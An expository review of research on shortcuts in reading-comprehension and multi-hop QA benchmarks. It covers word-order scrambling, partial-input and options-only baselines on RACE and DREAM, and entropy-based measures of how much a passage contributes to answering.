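Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024), in *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*, turned this objection into something measurable. From the words of "Sam throws the rock", anyone can recover the sentence, because rocks don't throw people. The words of "Sam beats John" fit two sentences with opposite meanings. A model that the researchers trained to restore word order got 94.8% of the first kind right and 50.6% of the second, no better than a coin toss. They then scored ordinary sentences by how much the scrambled version *t* gives away about the original *s*:

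pmi(*s*; *t*) = log₂ (*q*(*s* | *t*) / *p*(*s*)),

where *p*(*s*) is the probability of the sentence according to a language model and *q*(*s* | *t*) is its probability according to the restoring model, which has seen the scrambled words.

The higher this score, the more often RoBERTa gave the same answer before and after scrambling, across seven language tasks. The evidence for this overall trend is moderate (the interval for the effect is −0.09 to 3.67). Scrambling made little difference to judging whether a film review is positive, but did much more damage on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage and is the closest of the seven tasks to RACE.

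Sugawara and colleagues had anticipated the objection and checked by hand 20 RACE questions that BERT had answered correctly. With the words in each sentence shuffled, the annotators could still find a reasonable basis for the answer in 75% of the questions, and BERT answered 85% correctly. The objection largely holds for these questions, since most don't need word order and BERT need not have used a trick to answer them.

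When all the words of the passage were shuffled, the annotators found a basis for only 30% of the answers, while BERT still got 75% right. One question is about Chris Ulmer, a teacher who calls up his pupils one at a time to praise them. The correct answer is "He praises his students one by one", and the shuffled passage still contains "admiration", "individually" and "student". BERT may have linked these words to the option, or it may have chosen the option because it resembles a typical correct answer. The annotators judged that they could restore the original order for only one of the 20 questions. The sample is small, but a gap of nine questions in 20 is unlikely to be due to chance.

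Models may be better than people at repairing damaged text. In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) scrambled the letters inside words in three benchmarks, including the dialogues for 1,025 DREAM questions, and found that GPT-4 kept most of its original accuracy. The words stayed in order, so only their spelling needed repair. Restoring word order appears to be much harder. In *Language Re-generation* (2026), a model trained to undo different kinds of shuffling coped with local changes, but after a full shuffle it wrote fluent English that almost never matched the original sentence. Restoring a whole RACE passage of around 300 words should be harder still.

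Shuffling text also has little effect on recent language models. *Reasoning or a Semblance of it?* (2024) gave models questions that require combining two facts, and shuffling the words of both facts made very little difference. The paper raises the possibility that the models restore the word order internally. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.1 had to extract answers to difficult science questions from written chains of reasoning. Putting the lines of a chain in random order did not change their accuracy. This resembles the result for shuffled sentences on RACE, though finding a conclusion in a finished argument is easier than having to draw it.

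If models put scrambled text back in order, they should do so on any benchmark with similar sentences. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis shuffled the words of MNLI, where negative words can give away the answer, and of ANLI, a benchmark for the same task whose writers tried to fool strong models. Four open-weight models kept 32–52% of their above-chance accuracy on MNLI but at most 27% on ANLI. This suggests that the models relied partly on MNLI's cues, but it is not conclusive because ANLI's longer texts may be harder to put back in order.

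Their results also support the caution about wrong answers after an ablation. With the nouns deleted, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose one label for 87% of MNLI items. By raw score, it kept 22% of its above-chance accuracy, but correcting for its sudden preference for that label raised the figure to 49%. A model may thus fail on an altered question because the input is strange, even when the information it needs is still there.

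Nobody appears to have publicly repeated the ablations or the shuffled training on RACE or DREAM with a language model from 2025 or 2026.

### Questions meant to need two paragraphs

Deleting text avoids the restoration problem, because a model can't reorder words that are gone. Researchers have used deletion mostly on multi-hop questions, which are written so that the reader has to find one fact to look up another. HotpotQA has about 113,000 of them. Each comes with ten Wikipedia paragraphs, two that contain the necessary facts and eight that are irrelevant.

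In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) built a version of BERT that reads each question's ten paragraphs separately, so it cannot combine information from them. It estimates how likely each paragraph is to contain no answer, then takes its answer from the paragraph with the lowest estimate. It reached an F1 score of 67.1, against 69.8 for the best system at the time.

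One question asks for the former name of the animal that a Congolese nature reserve protects. Readers are meant to learn from one paragraph that the animal is the bonobo, and from another that its former name was the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so a reader can find the answer there without reading about the reserve.

People can do the same. On 200 questions of this linked kind, graduate students scored 87.4 with all ten paragraphs. Another group, who did not see one of the two necessary paragraphs, scored 82.1. Min and colleagues then examined 100 such questions:

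| Why one paragraph is or isn't enough | Share |
|---|---|
| The question needs both paragraphs | 27% |
| The irrelevant paragraphs offer no other answer of the right type | 35% |
| Part of the question is enough to identify the answer | 26% |
| The question asks for a single fact | 8% |
| The answer is wrong or ambiguous | 4% |

A large drop in score when sentences are removed is weak evidence that a benchmark's questions need several sentences. When Sugawara's team kept only the sentences most similar to the question, the score on HotpotQA fell from 63.6 to 16.9, the largest drop of any benchmark they tested. But Min and colleagues' model scored 67.1 on HotpotQA without ever combining two paragraphs, because it could choose which paragraph to use.

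Whether a question requires combining paragraphs depends as much on the irrelevant paragraphs as on the question. When Min and colleagues replaced those paragraphs with ones more likely to mislead their model, its score fell to 46.8. After they retrained the model on similar material, its score rose to 60.1, although it still did not combine paragraphs.

### The same questions with and without options

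Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, tested a model that scores each sentence against the question separately and picks the one most likely to contain the answer. It picked a sentence containing the answer for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions and 66.1% of questions in WikiHop, a similar benchmark with answer options. Random choice would succeed about 5% and 7% of the time, respectively.

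In one example, the question is where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. The reader is supposed to first identify the company as the Oberoi Group, but the sentence that names Delhi also contains "Oberoi", "hotel company" and "head office". Finding the right sentence is easier than extracting the answer from it, so these figures overstate how many questions the model could answer.

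To compare formats, Chen and Durrett also turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test by adding nine names picked at random from the paragraphs. A model that saw only the question and the options scored 68.0%, and two that also read the paragraphs scored 70.0% and 68.8%, so reading the paragraphs added at most two points. In the original format, where the answer is a span of the text, the stronger of these two found the exact answer to 42.5% of the questions and the weaker one to 18.8%, a difference that barely showed in the multiple-choice scores.

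The format also affected learning. The stronger model scored 76.0% on the multiple-choice version after training on spans, six points more than after training on the options. Adding more random options did not help. Chen and Durrett suggest that a model trained on options may learn which answers go with which questions, whereas one trained on spans has to search the text.

This is a warning for RACE and DREAM, which have the same format, but the comparison exaggerates the danger. Random names are poor distractors because many are the wrong type. Teachers write distractors to fit the question, and reading the passage raises BERT's score on RACE by 28 points, rather than two.

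### Deleting evidence from current models

Later benchmarks were designed to prevent these shortcuts. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020) introduced 2WikiMultiHopQA, on which a BERT model restricted to one paragraph scored 8.7 F1 points lower than on HotpotQA. The paper presents this gap as evidence that shortcuts work less well on the new dataset.

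In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) checked such claims with three current models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max). For each question a model answered correctly, they deleted one piece of the required evidence at a time and asked again. They measured the share of deletions after which the model no longer gave the right answer, averaged over questions. In the earlier notation, this is how often *f*(*σ*(*x*)) ≠ *y* among the items with *f*(*x*) = *y*. If every question needed all its evidence, the share would be close to 100%.

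| Benchmark | Accuracy with all the evidence | Accuracy with one piece deleted | Deletions that prevent a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 81.2% | 69.7% | 16.6% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 88.6% | 74.5% | 17.0% |
| MuSiQue | 87.4% | 65.4% | 27.4% |

Deleting the same amount of irrelevant text barely changed the scores, so the drop in accuracy came from losing the evidence. But that loss mattered in only about a sixth to a quarter of cases. By this measure, 2WikiMultiHopQA is no better than HotpotQA, even though BERT scores lower on it. A model can still answer correctly without the deleted evidence by inferring the answer from the remaining text, or by recalling it from training, since all three benchmarks draw on Wikipedia.

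Tao and colleagues then rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions. They replaced the real names with invented ones and added a complete false trail for each step, such as a nephew's manuscript in one museum alongside the son's manuscript in another. Deleting a piece of evidence now prevented a correct answer 94.4% of the time. With all the evidence, the three models still answered 68.5% to 83.5% of the rebuilt questions correctly. The models could combine several facts when they had to, but the original questions had rarely required it.

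## Choosing from the answer options alone

Tao and colleagues deleted the evidence for a question one piece at a time. A harsher test deletes the whole passage and the question, leaving the model with only the options. Models still score above chance on both RACE and DREAM, which they could not do if the teachers who wrote the tests had made every distractor as attractive as the keyed answer. General knowledge helps them rule out some options, and the wording of the options also gives them clues.

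### Removing part of every item

A partial-input test measures a model's accuracy after researchers have removed part of every item. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, set out the standard procedure:

1. Decide which part of the input to keep.
2. Reduce every training item and every test item to that part.
3. Train a new model on the reduced training items.
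4. Test it on the reduced test items.

A score above chance means that the remaining part contains clues to the answer.

Researchers had already run such tests on questions about pictures and on pairs of sentences. *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* (Kaushik and Lipton, 2018) was the first paper to apply them broadly to reading comprehension. Kaushik and Lipton replaced the question or passage with something uninformative instead of deleting it. They hid the question by giving each passage a random question but keeping the original answer. They hid the passage by swapping in a different one or, where the reader picks the answer from the passage, random words with the candidate answers scattered among them.

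| Benchmark | Whole item | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test (names) | 74.9% | 50.6% | 40.8% |
| Children's Book Test (common nouns) | 70.7% | 54.0% | 36.7% |
| CNN news articles | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| Who-did-What | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |
| SQuAD (exact matches) | 70.7% | 0.6% | 10.9% |

The first four rows are scores of the Gated-Attention Reader, and the last is from QANet, a span-selection network. The Children's Book Test has ten candidate words per question, so guessing would score about 10%, and a model that scores 50.6% without the story must be using other information. On one of the 20 tasks in bAbI, a set of short artificial stories, a model given only the question scored 91%, compared with 93% for a model given both the story and the question.

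Kaushik and Lipton urged researchers to publish such scores with every new benchmark. They did not test RACE, and their question-only models still saw the candidate answers, so the results don't separate the effect of the question from that of the candidates.

### How options point to the answer

Teachers have long known that careless options help pupils guess. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, a toolkit that looks for flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, use a list of 19 rules for writing questions, taken from a study of nursing exams. Several of the rules guard against cues in the options:

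- Length and detail. The keyed answer may be the longest or most specific option, because it is the only one that has to be strictly correct.
- An odd one out. One option may be of a different kind from the others, for example a drink in a list of household chemicals.
- Overlap. Writers often make distractors by changing one feature of the keyed answer, which leaves the keyed answer with the most in common with the rest. In an invented example, the options are "a red car", "a blue car", "a red bicycle" and "a green boat". The red car shares its colour with one option and its type with another, and no other option has two such links.

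The exam questions in RACE and DREAM contain similar patterns. In the RACE question about the first postage stamp, "in England" and "in America" are the only two options of the same kind, so someone who guesses between them has a 50% chance of being right. In DREAM's question about the man's birthday, the correct date is the middle of the three, because the likely mistakes on either side of it make good distractors.

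The option that differs from the others can also be a distractor that the writer added without much thought, as "in 1910" may have been. Whether a cue points towards the correct answer or away from it therefore depends on the test writers' habits.

### Training without the passage or the question

Si and colleagues, whose shuffled training passages showed how little BERT needed word order, also removed parts of the training items altogether. They fine-tuned BERT-large on what was left:

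| What the training items contained | MCTest (larger set) | RACE-M | RACE-H | MCScript | DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage, question and options | 69.3% | 75.6% | 64.7% | 87.7% | 62.8% |
| Passage and options | 59.5% | 57.7% | 57.8% | 84.5% | 62.2% |
| Question and options | 38.7% | 48.1% | 51.5% | 76.8% | 41.9% |
| Options only | 38.3% | 41.9% | 45.3% | 72.5% | 41.5% |
| No training, always choose the longest option | 35.0% | 29.1% | 29.2% | 55.0% | 34.3% |
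| Chance level | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 33.3% |

Si and colleagues trained these models on partial items but tested them on whole ones, whereas the standard procedure uses partial items for both. The 45.3% on RACE-H is therefore the score of a model that learned from the options alone but also saw the passage and question when tested. The extra text could raise the score, because pretraining may have taught BERT to prefer options that fit the text around them, or lower it, because the model never saw such input in training. The table measures how much BERT can learn about a benchmark from each part of its items.

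Given only the answer options, BERT scored 20.3 points above chance on RACE-H, compared with 39.7 when given whole items. That is about half of its above-chance accuracy, and on DREAM the share was 28%. Little of this comes from option length. Choosing the longest option beats guessing by about four points on RACE-H and by one point on DREAM, and a one-point difference on 2,041 questions could be luck.

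Adding the questions to the options raised the score by six points on RACE-H but only 0.4 on DREAM. A RACE question may still be answerable from general knowledge without its passage, but a question about what a speaker in a dialogue plans to do usually isn't.

Training without questions lowered BERT's score by 18 points on RACE-M but only 0.6 on DREAM. BERT evidently learned very little from DREAM's questions, perhaps because the options often make the question obvious. Anyone who reads "By train", "By bus" and "By plane" under a dialogue knows the question is about how somebody will travel. BERT was still given the questions during testing, so the result doesn't show that it could answer without them.

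### An options-only score for RACE

Two years later, Si, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, ran the test on RACE with both halves in place. They trained RoBERTa on the options alone and tested it on the options alone. It scored 39.8%, compared with 83.7% for RoBERTa trained and tested on whole items. After correction for guessing, 39.8% corresponds to knowing about a fifth of the answers. (RoBERTa scored far higher on options that the researchers had altered to mislead models, a problem for that kind of re-test.)

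The options-only figures for BERT from 2019 average 44.3% over the whole RACE test set, weighted by the number of questions in RACE-M and RACE-H. That is 4.5 points higher than RoBERTa's figure, although BERT is the weaker model, with about 68% on whole items. BERT probably benefited from the passages and questions it saw during the test, though the two studies may also have trained their models differently. RoBERTa's 39.8% is therefore the better estimate of how accurately a model can answer from RACE's options alone.

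It may still be too low, because BERT and RoBERTa score each option without access to the other three. They can learn that long options, or options with the word "and", tend to be correct, but they can't detect which option is most or least similar to the others. A model that reads all four options together could use both kinds of cue.

The score also doesn't show which cues RoBERTa used. *Beyond Leaderboards*, a 2020 survey of methods for finding weaknesses in similar benchmarks, makes this point about partial-input tests in general. Some of the 39.8% may come from the exam writers' habits, and some from general knowledge that certain options are unlikely to be true of anything.

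### Language models that see only the options

The models in these experiments could learn the question writers' habits from tens of thousands of RACE questions. Language models that answer from a prompt see far fewer examples. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four such models, LLaMA-2 70B, Falcon 40B, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-2, the options without the questions, with 5 to 25 worked examples in the prompt. They used three benchmarks with four options per question: ARC Challenge, MMLU (questions from 57 academic subjects) and HellaSwag, in which the model chooses the most sensible continuation of a short text.

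In 11 of the 12 combinations, the model did significantly better than one that always picks the most common answer letter. The highest score was LLaMA's 58.5% on HellaSwag, 33 points above that baseline. People wrote HellaSwag's correct endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so a difference in style may reveal the answer.

The first of three explanations the researchers tested was that the models had memorised the benchmarks. They showed the models each question with four copies of the correct answer, with four blank options, or with no options at all, so that only a model that remembered the correct letter could do better than chance. The models beat the baseline only once, by a small margin. This rules out memory of the letters, but a model could still have memorised the answers themselves and recognised them in any order.

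The second explanation was that some options look correct on their own. The researchers showed the model one option at a time and asked whether it was true or false. To compare the results with ordinary accuracy, they let *T* be the set of options that the model called true and scored each question as

- 1/4 if *T* is empty,
- 0 if *T* is not empty but leaves out the keyed answer,
- 1/|*T*| if *T* contains the keyed answer.

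When a model judges one option at a time, its score is the chance of picking the keyed answer by guessing among the options it judges correct. On ARC and MMLU, the models scored lower this way than when they saw all four options together, so comparing the options must have helped. That supports the suspicion that RoBERTa's 39.8% on RACE understates how much the options alone reveal about the answer. On HellaSwag, Mixtral and Phi-2 scored higher with one option at a time.

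The third explanation was that the models work out the missing question. The researchers asked each model to write a question that fits the options, then to answer it. Its accuracy on ARC and MMLU was close to its accuracy with the options alone. In 50 ARC cases where LLaMA reached the keyed answer this way, at least one option answered its question in 43, and 18 of those 43 questions had the same meaning as the original. In 50 cases where LLaMA picked a wrong answer, none of its questions matched the original. But writing a question first and answering from the options alone often succeeded on different questions (the average kappa was 0.32), so reconstructing the question is at most one of several strategies.

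### Picking the odd one out or reconstructing the question

A model can sometimes answer a question correctly by picking the odd one out among the options. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) gives an example from ARC. The question asks which object would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro, seeing only the options, chose the car engine because it was the only object not found in a kitchen. This was the correct answer, but the model needed no chemistry to reach it. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, which is also correct, the model wrongly chose the glass bottle.

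Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues describe a question where two strategies lead to the same answer. The options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model may pick the can because it is the only drink. Or it may infer from the other three, which don't break down or can't be recycled, that the question is about recycling, and pick the can for that reason. The second strategy requires some of the knowledge the question was meant to test.

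Balepur, Desai and Rudinger tested 12 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, on 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and Super GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. All the models beat chance when shown only the answer options, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning step by step before answering improved accuracy in most of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when models saw both the question and the options, but in only 15 when they saw just the options. Letting GPT-5 Mini reason more made little difference.

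The researchers then read 180 of the models' written-out chains of reasoning on ARC and classified the strategies. Some relied on shallow cues, such as picking 1.5 from a list of numbers because it looked the messiest. More often the models recalled facts, eliminated false statements, noticed what the options had in common, or guessed what the question was. When a model guessed the question and chose the answer marked correct, its guess matched the original question 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When it chose a wrong answer, the rates were 9% and 13%.

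A model's written reasoning may not be what led it to its answer. The researchers treat the reasoning as soft evidence, although in one of their checks GPT-5 could predict a model's answer from its reasoning more than 90% of the time. The match rates are stronger evidence because they don't depend on the model's explanation being accurate. They could still partly reflect memorization if the questions were in the models' training data.

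The BenchMarker toolkit makes this distinction automatically. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each answer from the options alone and guess what the question was. If the majority answer is correct, another model compares the guessed question with the original, and the toolkit reports a shortcut only when the two don't match. On 271 questions that people had also judged, GPT-5 agreed with them 82% of the time (kappa 0.61).

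The check makes the most difference on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The three models answered 83% of its questions correctly from the options, but BenchMarker classed only 6% as having a shortcut, compared with 12% for MMLU and 31% for HellaSwag. BenchMarker also found 47% of the TruthfulQA questions online, so the models may have recognised the options and remembered some questions instead of working them out. The check can also overcount shortcuts, because it treats a lucky guess as one.

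BenchMarker's audit covered 12 benchmarks but not RACE or DREAM, and its distinction would matter less for them. In a science test, a model that reconstructs the question from the options can answer it from knowledge, which is what the test measures. In a reading test, the answer is supposed to come from the passage. One RACE question asks why Jenny stays at home, and the options are that she likes cooking, loves her husband, doesn't have a job or doesn't want to work. The question is easy to guess from these options, but only the passage states that she has no job. A model that chooses correctly without the passage has skipped the reading that the test is meant to measure, even if it worked out the question.

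How well a model can judge answer options without the question depends on the form of the options. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, a 2026 study of legal exam questions, tried filtering the questions and rewriting the distractors to stop models from answering from the options alone, but both methods failed. The researchers then gave the two models that had done best without the questions, one of them GPT-5.6, 1,655 questions from Swiss university law exams, and found no sign that either could answer these without the question. Every option in this set refers to numbered statements in the question, such as "ii and iii", and means nothing by itself.

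Some RACE questions have options such as "nine" and "ten", which reveal little about the answer. Others require picking the true statement from four, and a reader can assess those options one by one. Nobody appears to have compared options-only scores on the two kinds of question.

### Cues that a model could use but may not

Even a high options-only score doesn't establish how a model behaves when it also has the passage. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* that a model trained on part of the input is a different model from one trained on all of it. RoBERTa had to learn from RACE's options when it was trained on them alone, but it may have learned to read the passages when it was given them too.

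In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) used SNLI to test whether models ignore context. SNLI is a benchmark of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. RoBERTa scored 70% when it saw only the second sentence and 91% when it saw both. They took pairs that a simple model or the second-sentence-only RoBERTa had got right, and rewrote the first sentence so that the correct answer changed. For example, they changed a girl walking an ox in a green field to a girl riding an ox through the Sahara, which turned "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" from a contradiction into a valid conclusion. A model that looked only at the second sentence would have kept its old answer.

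The RoBERTa trained on whole pairs got between 76% and 90% of the edited pairs right in five of the six kinds of change. In the sixth, where a pair with no clear relation became a valid conclusion, it got 42%. On 300 items from a related task, it scored about 75%. Srikanth and Rudinger concluded that partial-input scores are a warning that a model might ignore the context, but don't prove that it does. The model's average over the six kinds was 73%, well below its 91% on ordinary pairs. The cues may still have influenced it, though the edited sentences may also have been harder.

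Elazar and colleagues automated the idea and applied it to ten datasets, three of them in reading comprehension: SQuAD 2.0, DuoRC and NewsQA, which include questions that have no answer in the passage. They kept each question but replaced its passage with one from another item, then counted how often the model switched to "no answer", as an attentive model should. How much models relied on partial input varied mainly with the dataset, and models did not always use a strong cue in the data. GPT-3, tested on sentence pairs, became less attentive as the researchers added examples to its prompt, even though its accuracy rose, so a rising score can hide a growing dependence on cues.

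This test doesn't transfer directly to RACE, which has no "no answer" option, but the existing figures set an upper limit on how much the options contribute. If RoBERTa, when it sees whole items, still uses only the options to answer every question it could get right from them, those questions account for 39.8 of its 83.7 points. The remaining 43.9 points must then come from the passage, the question or a comparison of the options with them. The options' true contribution could be anywhere from 0 to 39.8 points.

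BenchMarker provides some indirect evidence from newer models. Ten models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and Command families answered whole items from the 12 benchmarks. They averaged 77% both on questions with a shortcut and on those without, and removing the questions with shortcuts did not change the models' ranking. If the models had used the shortcuts when they could see the question, they should have scored higher on the questions that had them. However, those questions could be harder in some other way, which would cancel the advantage.

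Editing a single cue tests more directly whether a model relies on it. The October 2026 study *Auditing Failure Attribution* does this with models that judge where an AI agent's work went wrong. The researchers move one cue and leave the error where it was, so any change in the verdict must come from the cue. The equivalent on RACE would be to lengthen a distractor without making it true.

### Cues that a partial-input test misses

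A low score on a partial-input test is no guarantee either. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this by planting an artificial cue in SNLI. They added one code letter to the first sentence of each pair and another to the second, according to this scheme:

| | B in the second sentence | D in the second sentence | F in the second sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in the first sentence** | follows | neither | contradicts |
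| **C in the first sentence** | contradicts | follows | neither |
| **E in the first sentence** | neither | contradicts | follows |

Each letter occurs equally often with each answer, so one sentence's letter does not help a model predict the answer, but a model that sees both sentences can get the answer from the two letters without understanding either sentence.

They also found a natural cue of this kind. BERT scored 70.1% on SNLI from the second sentence alone. With just the last noun of the first sentence added, it scored 74.6% and got right 15% of the questions it had previously got wrong. For example, people near cameras in SNLI tend to be smiling, and BERT correctly answered that the sentences contradict each other when it was given only "The young boy is crying" and the word "camera".

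QANet almost never found the exact answer to a SQuAD question without the passage, mostly because SQuAD answers are taken from the passage itself. Kaushik and Lipton judged SQuAD unusually well designed because of this low score, but word matching can still solve many of its questions once a model has the passage.

The same caution applies to DREAM, which seems to have fewer shortcuts than RACE in the removal experiments. An options-only test can't detect word matching, because the options don't show which of them repeats words from the dialogue. Yet on DREAM, the sliding window with distance, which matches words, scored three points higher than BERT trained on the options alone.

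## Answering without the passage from general knowledge or memory

A reader who sees the question and the options can rule out more answers than a reader who sees only the options. One RACE++ item asks pupils to complete "Mina's sister's name is" with Sue, Emma, Jenny or David. Anyone who knows that David is usually a man's name can rule it out and guess among the other three, which raises the chance of a right answer from 25% to 33.3%. The passage, about the clothes that several friends like, gives the answer by mentioning "Her sister Emma" just after describing Mina.

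Knowledge alone can also be enough to answer a question, as it is for a reader who has heard of the Penny Black. A language model may have a further advantage, because its training data could include the same exam question from the web. It could then answer from memory, without reading the passage or using general knowledge.

### Accuracy without the passage

Liusie, Raina and Gales (2022), in *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension*, fine-tuned ELECTRA, a pretrained model with 340 million parameters, on three benchmarks. They trained one version on whole items and another without the passages, then tested each on items of the same kind. In the 2023 version of the paper, Liusie and colleagues added versions that saw only the options, or the passage and the options without the question:

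| What the model saw | RACE++ | Cosmos QA | ReClor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options only | 41.8% | 57.4% | 49.0% |
| Question and options | 57.3% | 68.5% | 51.8% |
| Passage and options | 68.2% | 79.0% | 68.4% |
| Passage, question and options | 85.0% | 84.5% | 69.8% |

RACE++, Cosmos QA and ReClor all have four options per question, so chance is 25%. Without the passages, the model kept 54% of its above-chance accuracy on RACE++, 73% on Cosmos QA and 60% on ReClor. Its options-only score on RACE++ is close to the 39.8% that RoBERTa reached on RACE in the same test. Adding the question raised the model's RACE++ accuracy by almost 16 points, which cues in the options can't explain.

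The model could still have learned some habit of the exam writers that involves both the question and the options. To check this, Liusie and colleagues tested the models trained on RACE++ on the other two benchmarks, without further training:

| Trained on RACE++ | Tested on Cosmos QA | Tested on ReClor |
|---|---|---|
| Options only | 21.4% | 34.0% |
| Question and options | 54.0% | 34.8% |
| Passage, question and options | 70.1% | 48.6% |

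The cues the options-only model learned from RACE++ did not help on Cosmos QA, where it scored below chance. Adding the question raised accuracy to 54.0%. Chinese teachers wrote most of RACE++'s questions, while crowd workers wrote Cosmos QA's questions about personal blogs, so the two groups are unlikely to share many writing habits. Liusie and colleagues concluded that the model had learned a skill that works across benchmarks and is unrelated to comprehension. The skill is probably recognizing which answers fit which questions. It seems to help little on ReClor, where adding the question raised accuracy by less than a point. Many of ReClor's questions use standard wording, such as asking which option weakens the argument, and mean little without the argument.

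Transfer in the other direction was weaker. A model trained on Cosmos QA without passages scored 38.7% on RACE++, so some of the 57.3% probably comes from patterns specific to RACE++. But Cosmos QA has only a quarter as many training questions, which may also explain part of the difference.

### The effective number of options

An average of 57.3% could mean that the model is fairly sure of every answer, or that it is certain of some and guesses at the rest. To tell these apart, Liusie and colleagues looked at the probabilities that the model gives to the options of each question. Their first measure starts from the entropy of these probabilities, a standard measure of uncertainty in bits:

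*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, summed over the options,

and converts it into an effective number of options:

*N* = 2^*H*.

If the model gives each of four options a probability of 0.25, *H* is 2 bits and *N* is 4. If it is certain of one option, *H* is 0 and *N* is 1. A reader of the question about Mina's sister who rules out David and has no preference among the other three has *H* = log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits and *N* = 3. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1,

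*H* = 0.7 × 0.515 + 3 × 0.1 × 3.322 = 1.36 bits, and *N* = 2^1.36 ≈ 2.6.

The effective number of options is misleading when the model's probabilities are inaccurate. A model that gives 0.99 to a wrong option has an effective number of options close to 1, even though its answer is wrong. Liusie and colleagues found that their models were slightly overconfident, with an average top probability about five points above their accuracy. They corrected this by dividing the model's scores for the options by a constant before turning them into probabilities, and chose the constant so that average confidence equalled accuracy. The correction doesn't change which option has the highest score, so accuracy stays the same.

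After the correction, the version without passages was almost certain of its answer on a substantial number of RACE++ questions. On others it narrowed the choice to two or three effective options, which suggests that it could rule out weak distractors but not find the answer. Its accuracy fell steadily as the effective number of options rose, so its confidence was a good predictor of whether it was right.

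Anyone who repeats this with a newer language model will need a similar correction. Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, gave 18 open-weight models exam questions, including 756 on reading, and compared the models' probabilities with real pupils' answers. The larger models put almost all their probability on one option, even where pupils' answers were spread over several. Without rescaling, the effective number of options would be close to 1 for nearly every question.

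### How much the passage adds

A question can be hard to answer without its passage simply because it is a bad question that nobody can answer with the passage either. The second measure therefore compares the model's uncertainty without the passage and with it:

*I* = *H*(without the passage) − *H*(with the passage).

Suppose the model gives the four options probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 without the passage, and 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 with it. The entropy falls from 1.36 to 0.24 bits, so the passage adds about 1.1 bits. For the question about Mina's sister, the passage would take the reader from three equally likely names to one, a gain of 1.58 bits. With four options, a passage can add at most 2 bits.

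Liusie and colleagues call this an approximation of the mutual information between the passage and the answer. True mutual information is never negative, but their estimate was negative for a small share of questions, where the model became less certain after seeing the passage. They attribute this to imperfect models, but mutual information is an average over passages, and a single surprising passage can make even an ideal reader less certain. The version without passages did badly on these questions because, according to Liusie and colleagues, general knowledge conflicts with the passage.

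### What people could answer without the passage

Liusie and colleagues gave RACE++ questions to three graduate students to test whether people could take the same shortcut. The students answered 200 questions without passages, 100 on which the model without passages was most certain and 100 on which it was least certain. They also answered 100 questions first without the passage and then with it. These were the 50 to which the passage added most by the second measure and the 50 to which it added least.

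| | Students | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without passages, 100 questions the model was surest of | 91.7% | 99.0% |
| Accuracy without passages, 100 questions it was least sure of | 31.7% | 24.3% |
| Gain from the passage, 50 questions where it added most | 69.3 points | 68.0 points |
| Gain from the passage, 50 questions where it added least | 24.7 points | 3.3 points |

The students' 91.7% is good evidence that the model's confident answers rested on knowledge that people also have. The students are very unlikely to have memorised the questions, and they hadn't learned the question writers' habits from tens of thousands of RACE++ items. The result doesn't show how common such questions are, because the 100 the model was most confident about are under 2% of the 5,642 in the test set. Graduate students also know more than the schoolchildren who sat these exams, and a 13-year-old might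 have to read the passage to answer the same questions.

Liusie and colleagues offer both measures to exam writers as an automatic warning that a question may not need its passage. They caution that a question that passes the check can still be poor for other reasons.

### How much of the passage a reader needs

In a follow-up, *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests*, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2023) extended the comparison to spoken language. They trained both versions of ELECTRA only on RACE++ and tested them on DREAM's dialogues and on IBM-Debater, a set of 200 recorded speeches on 50 controversial topics, where the question is whether the speaker is for or against the topic.

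| Benchmark | Chance level | Without passages | With passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE++ | 25.0% | 59.1% | 86.8% |
| DREAM | 33.3% | 46.1% | 86.0% |
| Cosmos QA | 25.0% | 52.8% | 73.2% |
| IBM-Debater (typed transcripts) | 50.0% | 50.0% | 65.0% |
| ReClor | 25.0% | 38.0% | 48.8% |

The scores differ by a few points from those in the first study, probably because the team retrained the models. Without the passages, the model kept 24% of its above-chance accuracy on DREAM and 55% on RACE++. On IBM-Debater it scored exactly at chance, because every topic has equal numbers of speeches for and against, so knowing the topic doesn't help.

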